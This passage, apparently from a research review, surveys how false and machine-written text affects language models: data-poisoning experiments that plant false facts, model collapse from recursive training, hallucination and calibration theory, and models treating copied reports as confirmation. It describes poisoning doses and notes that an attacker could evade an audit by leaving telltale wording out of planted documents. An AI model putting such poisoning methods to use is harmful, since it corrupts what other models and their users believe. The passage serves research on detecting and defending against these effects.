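This result comes from three runs of one model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the researchers added false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them, correction left accuracy in the game at 82.7%, down from 88.8%, and the comparison with clean models showed no consistent difference. Correction also ruined the game performance of Llama and Gemma models that had never been poisoned, so the extra training can do harm by itself. Still, the experiment shows that a corrected answer is poor evidence that the model itself has been repaired.

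### An arson story without its number

Tian and Rizoiu also trained Qwen models on the Facebook posts about 183 arrested arsonists in the Australian bushfires. They mixed 100 short passages into 256,000 tokens of other text, so the passages made up 1.76% of tokens. Control models trained on corrected posts or on neutral text. Each group answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions or public briefings in each of three runs.

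The models trained on the false posts reported arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answers were to questions that didn't mention arson. Only seven gave the number 183, and others gave 133, 13 or 18, so an auditor who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers. The number of false answers ranged from two of 12 in one run to eight of 12 in another.

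A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages described arrests for arson, models repeated the claim of arrests in 58.3% of answers if the number was the correct 24, and in 66.7% if it was 183. When the passages described 183 people being charged, no answers claimed arrests, but 41.7% repeated the number. Correcting only the number in a false story would therefore still leave models repeating most of the story.

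Decisions based on the false number, 183, did not improve as that number became less common in replies. Tian and Rizoiu asked how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires, then checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. The true figure is 24, so a reply above either threshold produced a wrong decision. As training went on, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to three, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 because many replies had changed to 133, which is still above both thresholds. Neutral training also led to 68 wrong decisions, so the posts caused only part of the problem. When a prompt explained the difference between charges and other legal action, the arrest claims disappeared from all 12 answers.

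### How concentrated the doses were

A stray false page on the web makes up a much smaller share of training data than the false text in any of these experiments. False documents made up half of Slocum and colleagues' training mix and up to all of Churina and colleagues'. In the capital game, false statements supplied about 35% of the tokens at the main dose. The pretraining experiments described earlier mostly used shares between 0.001% and 0.1%. Ten thousand of Slocum and colleagues' documents would be about 0.00005% of a corpus of ten trillion tokens.

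The falsehoods were also more likely to take hold because the researchers added them after pretraining, when no later text would compete with them unless the researchers supplied it. The results are therefore most relevant to developers who update a finished model on a small, recent collection of text, such as a month of news or a company's own files. In a collection that small, a single false story can make up a large part of the training text on a subject.

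### What a question-and-answer audit can miss

As with vaccine misinformation, general benchmarks were of little use for detecting the learned falsehoods. Tian and Rizoiu tested a Qwen model trained on false capital cities with 14,042 exam questions covering many subjects. It scored 4.39 points below the original model but only 0.31 points below a control with matched truthful training, and that 0.31-point difference is small enough to be chance.

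Direct questions also differ from most of what people ask a model to do. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested models on 300 false premises, each presented alone and inside routine tasks with a set output format. Models often went along with a false premise in a task even though they corrected it when it was presented alone. To find out whether a model will tell patients about bixonimania, an auditor should therefore ask it to draft a leaflet on sore eyes as well as ask whether the disease exists.

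That works only if the auditor already suspects the claim. When they don't, side effects may help them detect it. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts, while their scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed. Slocum and colleagues used a simpler method and asked the model whether it had any surprising beliefs. It often named the implanted claim, probably because so many of the training documents had called the claim surprising. An attacker could evade this method by leaving such descriptions out of the documents.

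## Does training on model output erode factual knowledge?

Model collapse can erode a model's knowledge even when nobody deliberately adds false text to its training data, as researchers did in the experiments so far. It happens because earlier models wrote much of that data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output has little resemblance to the original data.

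The effect depends mostly on whether developers keep the human text. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, performance nearly always declines. If developers keep the human text and add machine text to it, average performance usually holds up, but models may still lose rare facts.

### How repeated copying loses information

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error, of which the most important is sampling error. Any corpus is finite, so it can miss things by chance. Suppose one in every 1,000 statements that a model writes mentions a rare but real eye disease, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those statements. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

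(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model has no other source, it never learns about the disease, and neither do the models that learn from it. There is also a 26% chance that the disease comes up at least twice and so becomes more common than before. On average its frequency stays at one in 1,000, but once it reaches zero it stays there.

A disease mentioned in one statement in 100 has only about a one in 23,000 chance of disappearing in the same step. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time a simple model takes to forget a word increases roughly linearly with how often the word occurred in the original corpus.

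Sampling error also narrows a range of numbers. Imagine a model that learns people's heights as a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) from M examples, then generates M heights for the next model. Maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method, chooses the curve that makes the examples most probable. It estimates the variance, a measure of spread, as the average squared distance from the examples' own mean. The examples are always slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is a little too small on average. Each generation multiplies the expected variance by

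1 − 1/M

With 100 examples, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). With 10,000 examples, 99% is left.

Statisticians correct this bias by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero eventually. To see how both can be true, suppose each generation is equally likely to raise or cut the variance by half. The expected variance stays constant, but one rise and one cut leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original, so the variance shrinks in most chains of models and grows very large in a few.

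The other two errors come from the model and its training. A model with too little capacity can't represent its data properly. If it can fit only one bell curve to the heights of adults and toddlers, it will generate many people of in-between heights, and the next model will be trained on them as if they were real. Training can also favour some patterns over others, even with unlimited data and a large enough model.

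### The *Nature* experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small open language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. They then split the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this output, continued the same way with each later model, and did five separate runs.

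When no original text was kept, the models got worse. The paper reports a drop in performance of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or that it rose from 20 to 28. On either reading, the models still predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original text in every generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

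Later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The models generated text with beam search, which may have added to the loss because it looks for highly probable continuations and so discards rare ones. But each passage started from human text, which probably slowed the decline. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, ran a similar experiment with ordinary random sampling and no human prompts. Over ten generations, perplexity rose from 47 to 102, and the training text kept 59% of its rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common). When 30% of each generation's text was newly drawn human writing, perplexity levelled off at 56,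 and the text kept 81% of its rare words.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In the main *Nature* experiment, each model's output replaced the earlier training text. On the web, though, old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the old data and adding to it. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new set of the same size.

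When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on test stories rose with every generation. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger dataset explains only part of the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow if each model estimates a single number, such as average height, from a batch of data. Let the random error from one batch have a variance of 1. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a new error to the old ones, and the variance after n generations is n. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only one of i batches at generation i. Its error moves the estimate by 1/i of its size and adds 1/i² to the variance. The total is

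1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. If developers discard the old data but generate i batches at generation i, each generation adds 1/i, and the total grows slowly without limit.

| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that error follows the same pattern in linear regression. Growing the dataset faster can also keep the error bounded. In the example, a synthetic dataset that grew with the square of the generation number would limit the error as well as keeping all the earlier data would. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) likewise finds that simple models collapse unless the dataset grows fast enough or developers keep the earlier data.

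After 1,000 generations of accumulation, human text makes up only 0.1% of the data, yet the error has hardly grown since the tenth generation. The early synthetic batches, which were close to the truth, are still in the training data. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves a similar result for maximum likelihood under standard assumptions, but also shows that collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly without some of them. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that mixing a shrinking share of human data into each generation eventually fails. The results probably differ because mixing doesn't keep the earlier batches.

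TinyStories is a poor test of factual knowledge, however. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its "real" stories at a kindergarten reading level, and average loss reveals little about how well a model learns rare content. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image experiment, a face-generating model's error rose slowly even with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

### Strong collapse from a one-percent share

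*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves that in linear regression, even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the model beyond a certain point.

The one-weight model of data poisoning described earlier shows why. If synthetic data replaces the planted text and makes up a share p of the corpus, the weight settles at p instead of 0, however large the corpus is, leaving a squared error of p². This matches Dohmatob and colleagues' result that, for very large datasets, the extra error is roughly p² times the mismatch between real and synthetic data.

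The collapse is called "strong" because more data can't remove it, but the damage may be tiny. In the example, the remaining error is 0.0001 when 1% of the training data is model output and 0.01 when 10% is. If the ordinary random error is 1/n for n examples, the error from a 1% share becomes the larger of the two only after 10,000 examples. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models generally degrade more when the mismatch is significant, although the trend can reverse for very large ones.

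Their definition of synthetic data covers any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so Victorian newspapers would count if the test used modern ones. They also assume a fixed mismatch, whereas in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory the mismatch comes from sampling error and shrinks as each batch gets larger. The two theorems are compatible because an error can stop growing without falling to zero.

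### Eight definitions of collapse

Much of the dispute is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers (*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, 2025). Some define it as rising average error, some as a distorted or narrower range of output, and one as smaller gains from extra data. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted the rise as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because its error had stopped rising.

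The *Nature* paper also mixes definitions. It proves that the fitted bell curve moves ever further from the original. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this happens because the mean drifts, not because the variance vanishes, as a reader could easily assume. Each generation shifts the mean by a random amount with an expected variance of σ²/M, where σ² is the original variance and M is the number of examples per generation. The expected squared shift after t generations is therefore tσ²/M. With 100 examples per generation, the typical shift after 100 generations is one original standard deviation.

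| Work | What each model trains on | Test of collapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, theory | Only the previous model's output | Spread and distance from the original | Spread vanishes and distance grows without limit |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All earlier data plus new output | Whether average error keeps growing | It stays bounded in text models and linear regression |
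| Dohmatob and colleagues | A fixed share of mismatched data in an ever larger corpus | Whether more data can remove the error | It can't |
| Le, *Nature*-style experiment | Model output with 0–50% new human text | Rare words kept after ten generations | 59% with no human text, 89% with half |

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long total collapse would take. In a simple model where each generation's corpus is a random sample of the previous one, the expected number of generations until collapse is proportional to the corpus's size times its entropy, a measure of its variety. They argue that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse begin.

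That is reassuring only about total collapse, in which a model can produce just one output. Whether a rare fact survives depends on how many times the corpus states it. A fact expected to appear once has about a 37% chance of being lost in a single generation, in a corpus of any realistic size. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models will lose some rare content, but say nobody knows how much or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the two papers are not independent.

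### Fluent answers and wrong facts

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tested factual knowledge directly. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on data in which the model's own continuations made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the text and Wikipedia made up the rest. They tested each generation on 500 exam questions about history, geography, religion and general facts.

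The researchers describe a decline in three stages. The model first answers reliably, then gives well-formed but wrong answers, and finally stops following instructions and scores close to chance. They call the middle stage knowledge collapse. It came late when 25% of the training text was synthetic and around the middle of the experiment at 50%. At 100%, it came early and led to the final stage. A developer who checked only whether the output read well could miss the middle stage.

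In one example about Indian religious history, the 50% model gave the correct answer with a probability of 0.95 after one generation, but a wrong answer with a probability of 0.98 by the eleventh. The original model had also got this question wrong, so the example can't show that training erased a fact the model knew well.

Prompt format also affected the scores. When half the training data was synthetic, accuracy on US history collapsed by the sixth generation with prompts that included worked examples, but stayed above chance until about the eighth with prompts that asked for short answers. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore be a loss of the ability to use a prompt.

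Training on text about world religions, the subject of one of the tests, slowed the decline in accuracy on that subject about 15-fold. At the reported rates, accuracy would fall by 0.8 percentage points over 14 generations instead of 11.7. This method helps a developer with a narrow purpose, but it doesn't protect subjects the developer leaves out, and the result comes from one small model and 100 questions.

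### Forgotten facts and outdated facts

Real exam questions can't show how often a corpus states each fact, so Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and varied how often the text mentioned them. In some runs, a share of the people moved to a different city between model generations. Each model trained on 30% new human-style text giving the current cities and 70% output from the previous model. (Other runs used 10% and 50%.) Each model started from either OPT-125m's original weights or the previous model's weights.

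| People who move each generation | Original weights: correct | Original weights: outdated | Inherited weights: correct | Inherited weights: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Models that started from the original weights and trained only on current text scored about 53% to 55%. That is far above the 19%, but these models also trained on more than three times as much current text, so the gap doesn't measure harm from synthetic text alone.

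Inheriting weights helped when the facts stayed the same, because each model added to what the previous one knew. When people moved, the inherited weights produced outdated answers, which were false but came from accurate copies of statements that had once been true.

Synthetic text can also preserve knowledge. Le trained simple word-counting models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In each generation, 10% of the training text was newly drawn from the book and the rest was model output. After 12 generations, the full mixture still contained 49% of the rare words in the starting corpus, although the newly drawn text contained only 15%. The other words had survived in the models' output. With no new text from the book, only 20% of the rare words remained.

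Collapse therefore differs from misinformation in both cause and effect. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that data poisoning involves an attacker, while collapse comes from ordinary drift in the data. Sampling error also affects claims regardless of whether they are true. It can remove the made-up disease bixonimania as easily as a real disease with the same number of mentions, while a popular misconception survives because many pages repeat it.

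The two problems combine when a model answers a question about something it has forgotten. Le's test always took the most probable of the 50 cities as the answer, so a model that had forgotten an address gave the wrong city. A real assistant with the same gap could hallucinate an answer, and if somebody published it, the next training corpus would contain that generated error instead of the rare fact.

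### Synthetic data that improves a model

Developers often generate training text deliberately, and they can choose what to generate and keep. But a model left to write its own exercises tends to write more of what it can already do. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on accumulated synthetic arithmetic problems. The model got better at some skills that were already strong, such as problems about money, and worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling.

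The KITE method estimates which skills a model lacks from the questions it gets wrong, then has the model write new questions on those skills. It samples several answers to each question and favours questions whose plausible answers disagree moderately, because full agreement usually means the question is too easy and very wide disagreement may mean it is too hard for the model. A stronger external model then checks and corrects the answers used for training.

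| Training data | Average score, Qwen-3-4B | Average score, Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 71.10% | 59.54% |
| Human-written | 71.92% | 60.70% |
| Self-Instruct (synthetic, not aimed at weaknesses) | 71.45% | 60.04% |
| KITE | 72.86% | 61.52% |

Synthetic data with verified answers beat human data by only about one percentage point. The external model also supplied knowledge from outside the loop, and the four benchmarks test mathematics, science and academic reasoning, so the results don't show that a model can recover a rare fact by generating more text.

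The source of the check matters, because a filter that keeps typical text speeds up collapse. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's output to which the model gave the highest probability, 5% of the rare words remained after ten generations, compared with 57% for a random half. In the word-counting models, favouring rare words kept more of them but made predictions worse, because it also kept unusual errors. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves that filtering by a model's own confidence can prevent collapse under certain conditions. Its result may differ from Le's because it uses confidence in an answer rather than the likelihood of a passage. Neither measure can reveal that a confident answer is false, but checking against an outside source can.

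### Which conditions resemble current practice?

Developers of the largest models keep their human text. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Meta's training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and that leading developers generally train new models from scratch. This is much closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. The closest match is probably the third of three arrangements tested in *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a selection. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, test loss seems to stabilise under this arrangement, although nobody has proved that it must.

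Large-scale pretraining on synthetic data also shows little sign of causing general collapse. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of training on rephrased web pages mixed with natural text did not make models worse. Training on newly written textbook-style material often did make them worse, even when it was mixed with a large proportion of natural text. A rephrased page can keep the facts in its human source, whereas a model writing a textbook page has to rely more on what it learned in training. Rephrasing also preserves false claims, as Graf and colleagues found with planted comments.

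A general collapse of the leading models is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep their archives and check the synthetic text they add. The risk is greater for a small developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own output. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues say in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* that evidence on the severity of collapse is still fragmented, partly because researchers measure it differently. Detectors such as Myakala, Namburi and colleagues' *SynthSentry* (2026) and loss functions such as *ForTIFAI* (2025) are meant to limit the damage.

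An archive of web pages collected before ChatGPT's release protects old knowledge better than new knowledge because it contains nothing about later events. Machine-written text is common among newer pages, especially on the obscure sites that may be the only source for a local fact. A fact from 2026 that appears on a handful of pages is therefore more vulnerable to erosion than an equally rare one from 2006. Retrieval can fill some of these gaps, but machine-written search results create a similar loop, which a later section describes.

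Models can keep up with new facts only if people find them and write them down, and people may do less of this if they can ask a model. Le represents this choice by valuing a correct answer at 1 and the effort of finding it at c. If asking a model takes no effort, people switch to it until its accuracy falls to 1 − c, where both choices are equally good. When c is 0.3, the model ends up 70% accurate and people are no better off than before it existed. If they can instead check an answer with an effort of 0.05 and research it themselves when it is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. Le has tested this only in simulation, and the strict result assumes that the effort is the same for everyone, but it suggests that easy ways to check an answer could also improve the text that later models learn from.

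## What does polluted evidence do to a model's confidence?

A wrong answer does less harm if the model gives it low confidence, because the user then has a reason to check it. Polluted evidence can make a model both more likely to repeat a false claim and more confident in it. In the earlier bushfire example, 70 of 100 pages give the false figure of 183 people charged with arson, so a model that matches the corpus is 70% confident in it. The model would correctly predict how often pages give this figure while being overconfident that it is true.

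One such error doesn't make a model miscalibrated, since a calibrated model gets three in ten answers wrong at 70% confidence. It becomes miscalibrated when false answers dominate the text on too many questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the most common answer to each appears in 70% of the relevant text. If that answer is true for 70 of the questions, the model is calibrated both to its corpus and to the world. Spammers then publish enough pages on 20 of those 70 questions to put a false answer in 70% of the text. The model still reports 70% confidence every time and is still calibrated to its corpus, but only 50 of its answers are right. Its expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.20, and its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29. A developer who tested it only on text held out from the same corpus would see no problem.

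### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that calibration to text causes errors even if every sentence in the corpus is true. A model is calibrated in this sense if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear about that often in natural text. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that can't be inferred from other facts. New text keeps mentioning such facts that the corpus missed, so a calibrated model must also produce statements that weren't in the corpus. Nothing in its training data separates the true ones from the false ones, and there are far more false birthdays than true ones, so nearly all of these statements are wrong.

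To estimate how often new text will mention a missing fact, statisticians use the share of facts in a sample that appear exactly once. In simplified form, the theorem is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the corpus grows and as false alternatives outnumber the facts. The bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, provided that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound implies no such errors for facts that appear repeatedly, such as capital cities. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found the same qualitative relationship in experiments, but its strength varied a lot between models and datasets.

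The theorem assumes that documents are true and independent of one another, and a corpus of generated pages can violate both assumptions. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, 200 of which appear once. If content farms copy each of those 200 onto one more page, every birthday appears at least twice, and the estimate falls from 20% to zero. The copies may help the model memorise those 200 birthdays, but they add no information about anyone else's. If the content farms also get some birthdays wrong, the model can learn those errors as well as making the ones the theorem predicts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, likewise expect higher error rates when training data contains errors.

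### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage it. These tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of their paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet it had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

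Guesses can enter the web without any sign of doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably".

There is little direct evidence on how polluted training data changes a model's calibration. The training experiments described so far mostly counted false answers or compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so they don't show whether confidence fell along with accuracy. Researchers have studied confidence more closely when the false text is in the prompt.

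### Ten pages from one source

Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 1, and a search then returns ten pages that all support it. Each page is right 60% of the time, so it is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to support a true claim as a false one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each independent page. But if all ten pages copied one source, only the first adds evidence.

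| Pages in support | Odds if independent | Confidence if independent | Confidence if all are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% | 60% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98% | 60% |

A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports would expect to be wrong roughly once in 60 times, but would be wrong 4 times in 10.

Many pages are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much confidence three agreeing reports from one source justify, starting from even odds, when each report is right 65% of the time. If the correlation between the reports' errors is 0.3, the three count as 1.7 independent reports and justify 74% confidence. If it is 0.6, they count as 1.3 and justify 69%. Separate pages written with the same chatbot could have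 correlated errors even if nobody copied anything, because agents built on similar models make the same mistakes (*Multi-Agent Screening*, 2026).

A model can't tell from the reports alone whether they are independent or copied. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no fixed rule using only the reports and their accuracy can be right in both cases. For two agreeing pages in the table, the correct confidence is 69% if they are independent and 60% if they are copies, although the pages could look identical in both cases. A model therefore needs to know where the pages got their information.

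### How models count copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether models make this mistake. They showed four models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
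|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation even when given the note. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, so it seemed to respond to the number of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the best use of the note, but without it, the model accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. A spammer can produce such wordings by having a chatbot rewrite one story.

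A forced choice between true and false can make a model look surer than it is, so the researchers also ran a version that allowed "Unsure". In that version, phi4 called 33% of false claims true after one report and 96% after three copies of it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 11% to 59%, and to 100% with three differently worded reports. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they were not otherwise detecting the lies.

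Copying is common in real news. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy from another outlet, mostly because of wire services, shared ownership and syndication.

Stronger models can calculate the right probability when they are told how accurate and how dependent the reports are. Shao and colleagues gave models this information in puzzles with two sources and three reports from each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model running without extended reasoning, treated three fully dependent reports as about 2.9 independent ones.

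When the prompt described the dependence only in words, Opus and Sol were that close in just 319 and 435 of 998 puzzles, respectively. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because the words left out numbers needed for the exact answer. Web pages rarely describe, even in words, how much they depend on one another. Knowing that documents share an origin may not be enough to weigh them correctly. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models checking medical claims gave too much weight to several papers from the same clinical trial.

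### A source that is no better than chance

Bayes' rule also shows how much a model should move when it knows a source's accuracy. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions that had four options. Each prompt said that a predictor was right with probability r, otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random, and had chosen a particular option this time. If that option is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If it is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − r)/3. The odds on the option should therefore change by a factor of

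3r / (1 − r)

At r = 25%, the predictor is no better than a random guess, so the factor is 1 and the hint should change nothing. Below 25%, the hint should make the option less likely.

The researchers ran each question at least 200 times with and without the hint and compared how often the model chose the named option. The table converts their average shifts in log-odds into factors.

| Stated accuracy | Factor under Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
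|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54 |

With the useless 25% predictor, Gemma chose the named option 72% of the time and Qwen 85%, up from 49% for both without a hint. A factor of 14.8 would suit a predictor that is right 83% of the time. Qwen responded about right to the 95% predictor, but it also followed a predictor described as always wrong. Gemma's choices barely changed with the stated accuracy.

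Both models could move away from an option when the hint was that "the answer is not" that one, so they weren't just repeating any letter in the prompt. They still moved slightly towards hints from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". When hints from a professor or a dog were inside a mock retrieved passage, a warning not to trust the passage weakened their effect but left it well above zero.

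These are very small models, and the near-perfect scores of Opus and Sol on Shao and colleagues' puzzles suggest that larger ones may do much better. The experiment also measured how often a model chose an answer, not the confidence it would state to a user. But small models are cheap to run, and a developer who uses one to read search results shouldn't assume that a warning label will protect the model.

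### Confidence when retrieved passages are wrong

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. For each question, the models read three retrieved Wikipedia passages and stated their confidence as a percentage. The average calibration error was above 0.4 for every model.

To find out why, the researchers gave two of the models a correct passage either alone or with two passages supporting a wrong answer. The false passages raised calibration error by 31.6% in one model and 35.1% in the other, while average confidence stayed about the same. The models apparently picked one of the conflicting answers and reported as much confidence as if there had been no conflict. Passages that were irrelevant, or on topic but unhelpful, increased average confidence.

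Models showed some caution in other experiments. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when none of the ten passages was helpful, accuracy generally fell and confidence became more spread out, but calibration still worsened. With one helpful passage, the models were mostly underconfident. Unhelpful passages may leave a model unsure because, unlike false ones, they don't give it a definite answer.

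The result can also depend on how researchers measure confidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found no significant difference in stated confidence between reliable and unreliable evidence. Measures based on token probabilities or repeated sampling, however, rose slightly when the evidence supported the answer only by coincidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which the probability a model assigned to its answer could rise after a user persuaded it to switch to a wrong one. A program that treats high probability as a sign of truth could therefore be more likely to accept an answer just after someone has misled the model.

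Models may be especially likely to adopt errors from machine-written pages. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models adopt a source's error more often if that wrong answer was already plausible to them. An error written by one chatbot is probably plausible to similar chatbots too.

### Abstaining when unsure

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each test question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points.

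Models follow such rules unevenly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when its confidence was low and when its instructions set a higher threshold. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which models abstained about as often whatever the stated penalty. Results improved when the researchers collected the models' stated confidence and applied the threshold afterwards.

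A model that follows the scoring rule perfectly can still choose wrongly between answering and abstaining if its confidence is inaccurate. With the ten copied pages, a model with 98% confidence in its answer would predict an average score of about 0.93 points. Its true chance of being right is 60%, so its average score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and it should have abstained. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the general point that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that its confidence matches its chance of being right.

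Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed, which reduced errors but also lost some correct answers. This check is unlikely to catch a false claim that a model has learned from many pages, because the model would probably give the same answer both times. Asking several models has the same weakness if they read the same text. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed still accepted rumours more than half the time after a majority vote or a review by a judge.

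### Recalibration and removing copies

Liu and colleagues used about 2,000 examples to fine-tune their models to assess each passage before stating their confidence. They report that this reduced calibration error by 10.9% on the kind of question used in training and 8.0% on others. Much of an error above 0.4 would remain, whether those figures are percentage points or relative reductions.

One method teaches a model to fall back on its own knowledge, and its confidence in that knowledge, when retrieved passages conflict. This makes sense if the model's knowledge is more reliable than the search results. It helps little with events after training, and it could backfire if the model learned the falsehood in pretraining. It also depends on a visible conflict, so it doesn't help when the search returns only copies of the same false story.

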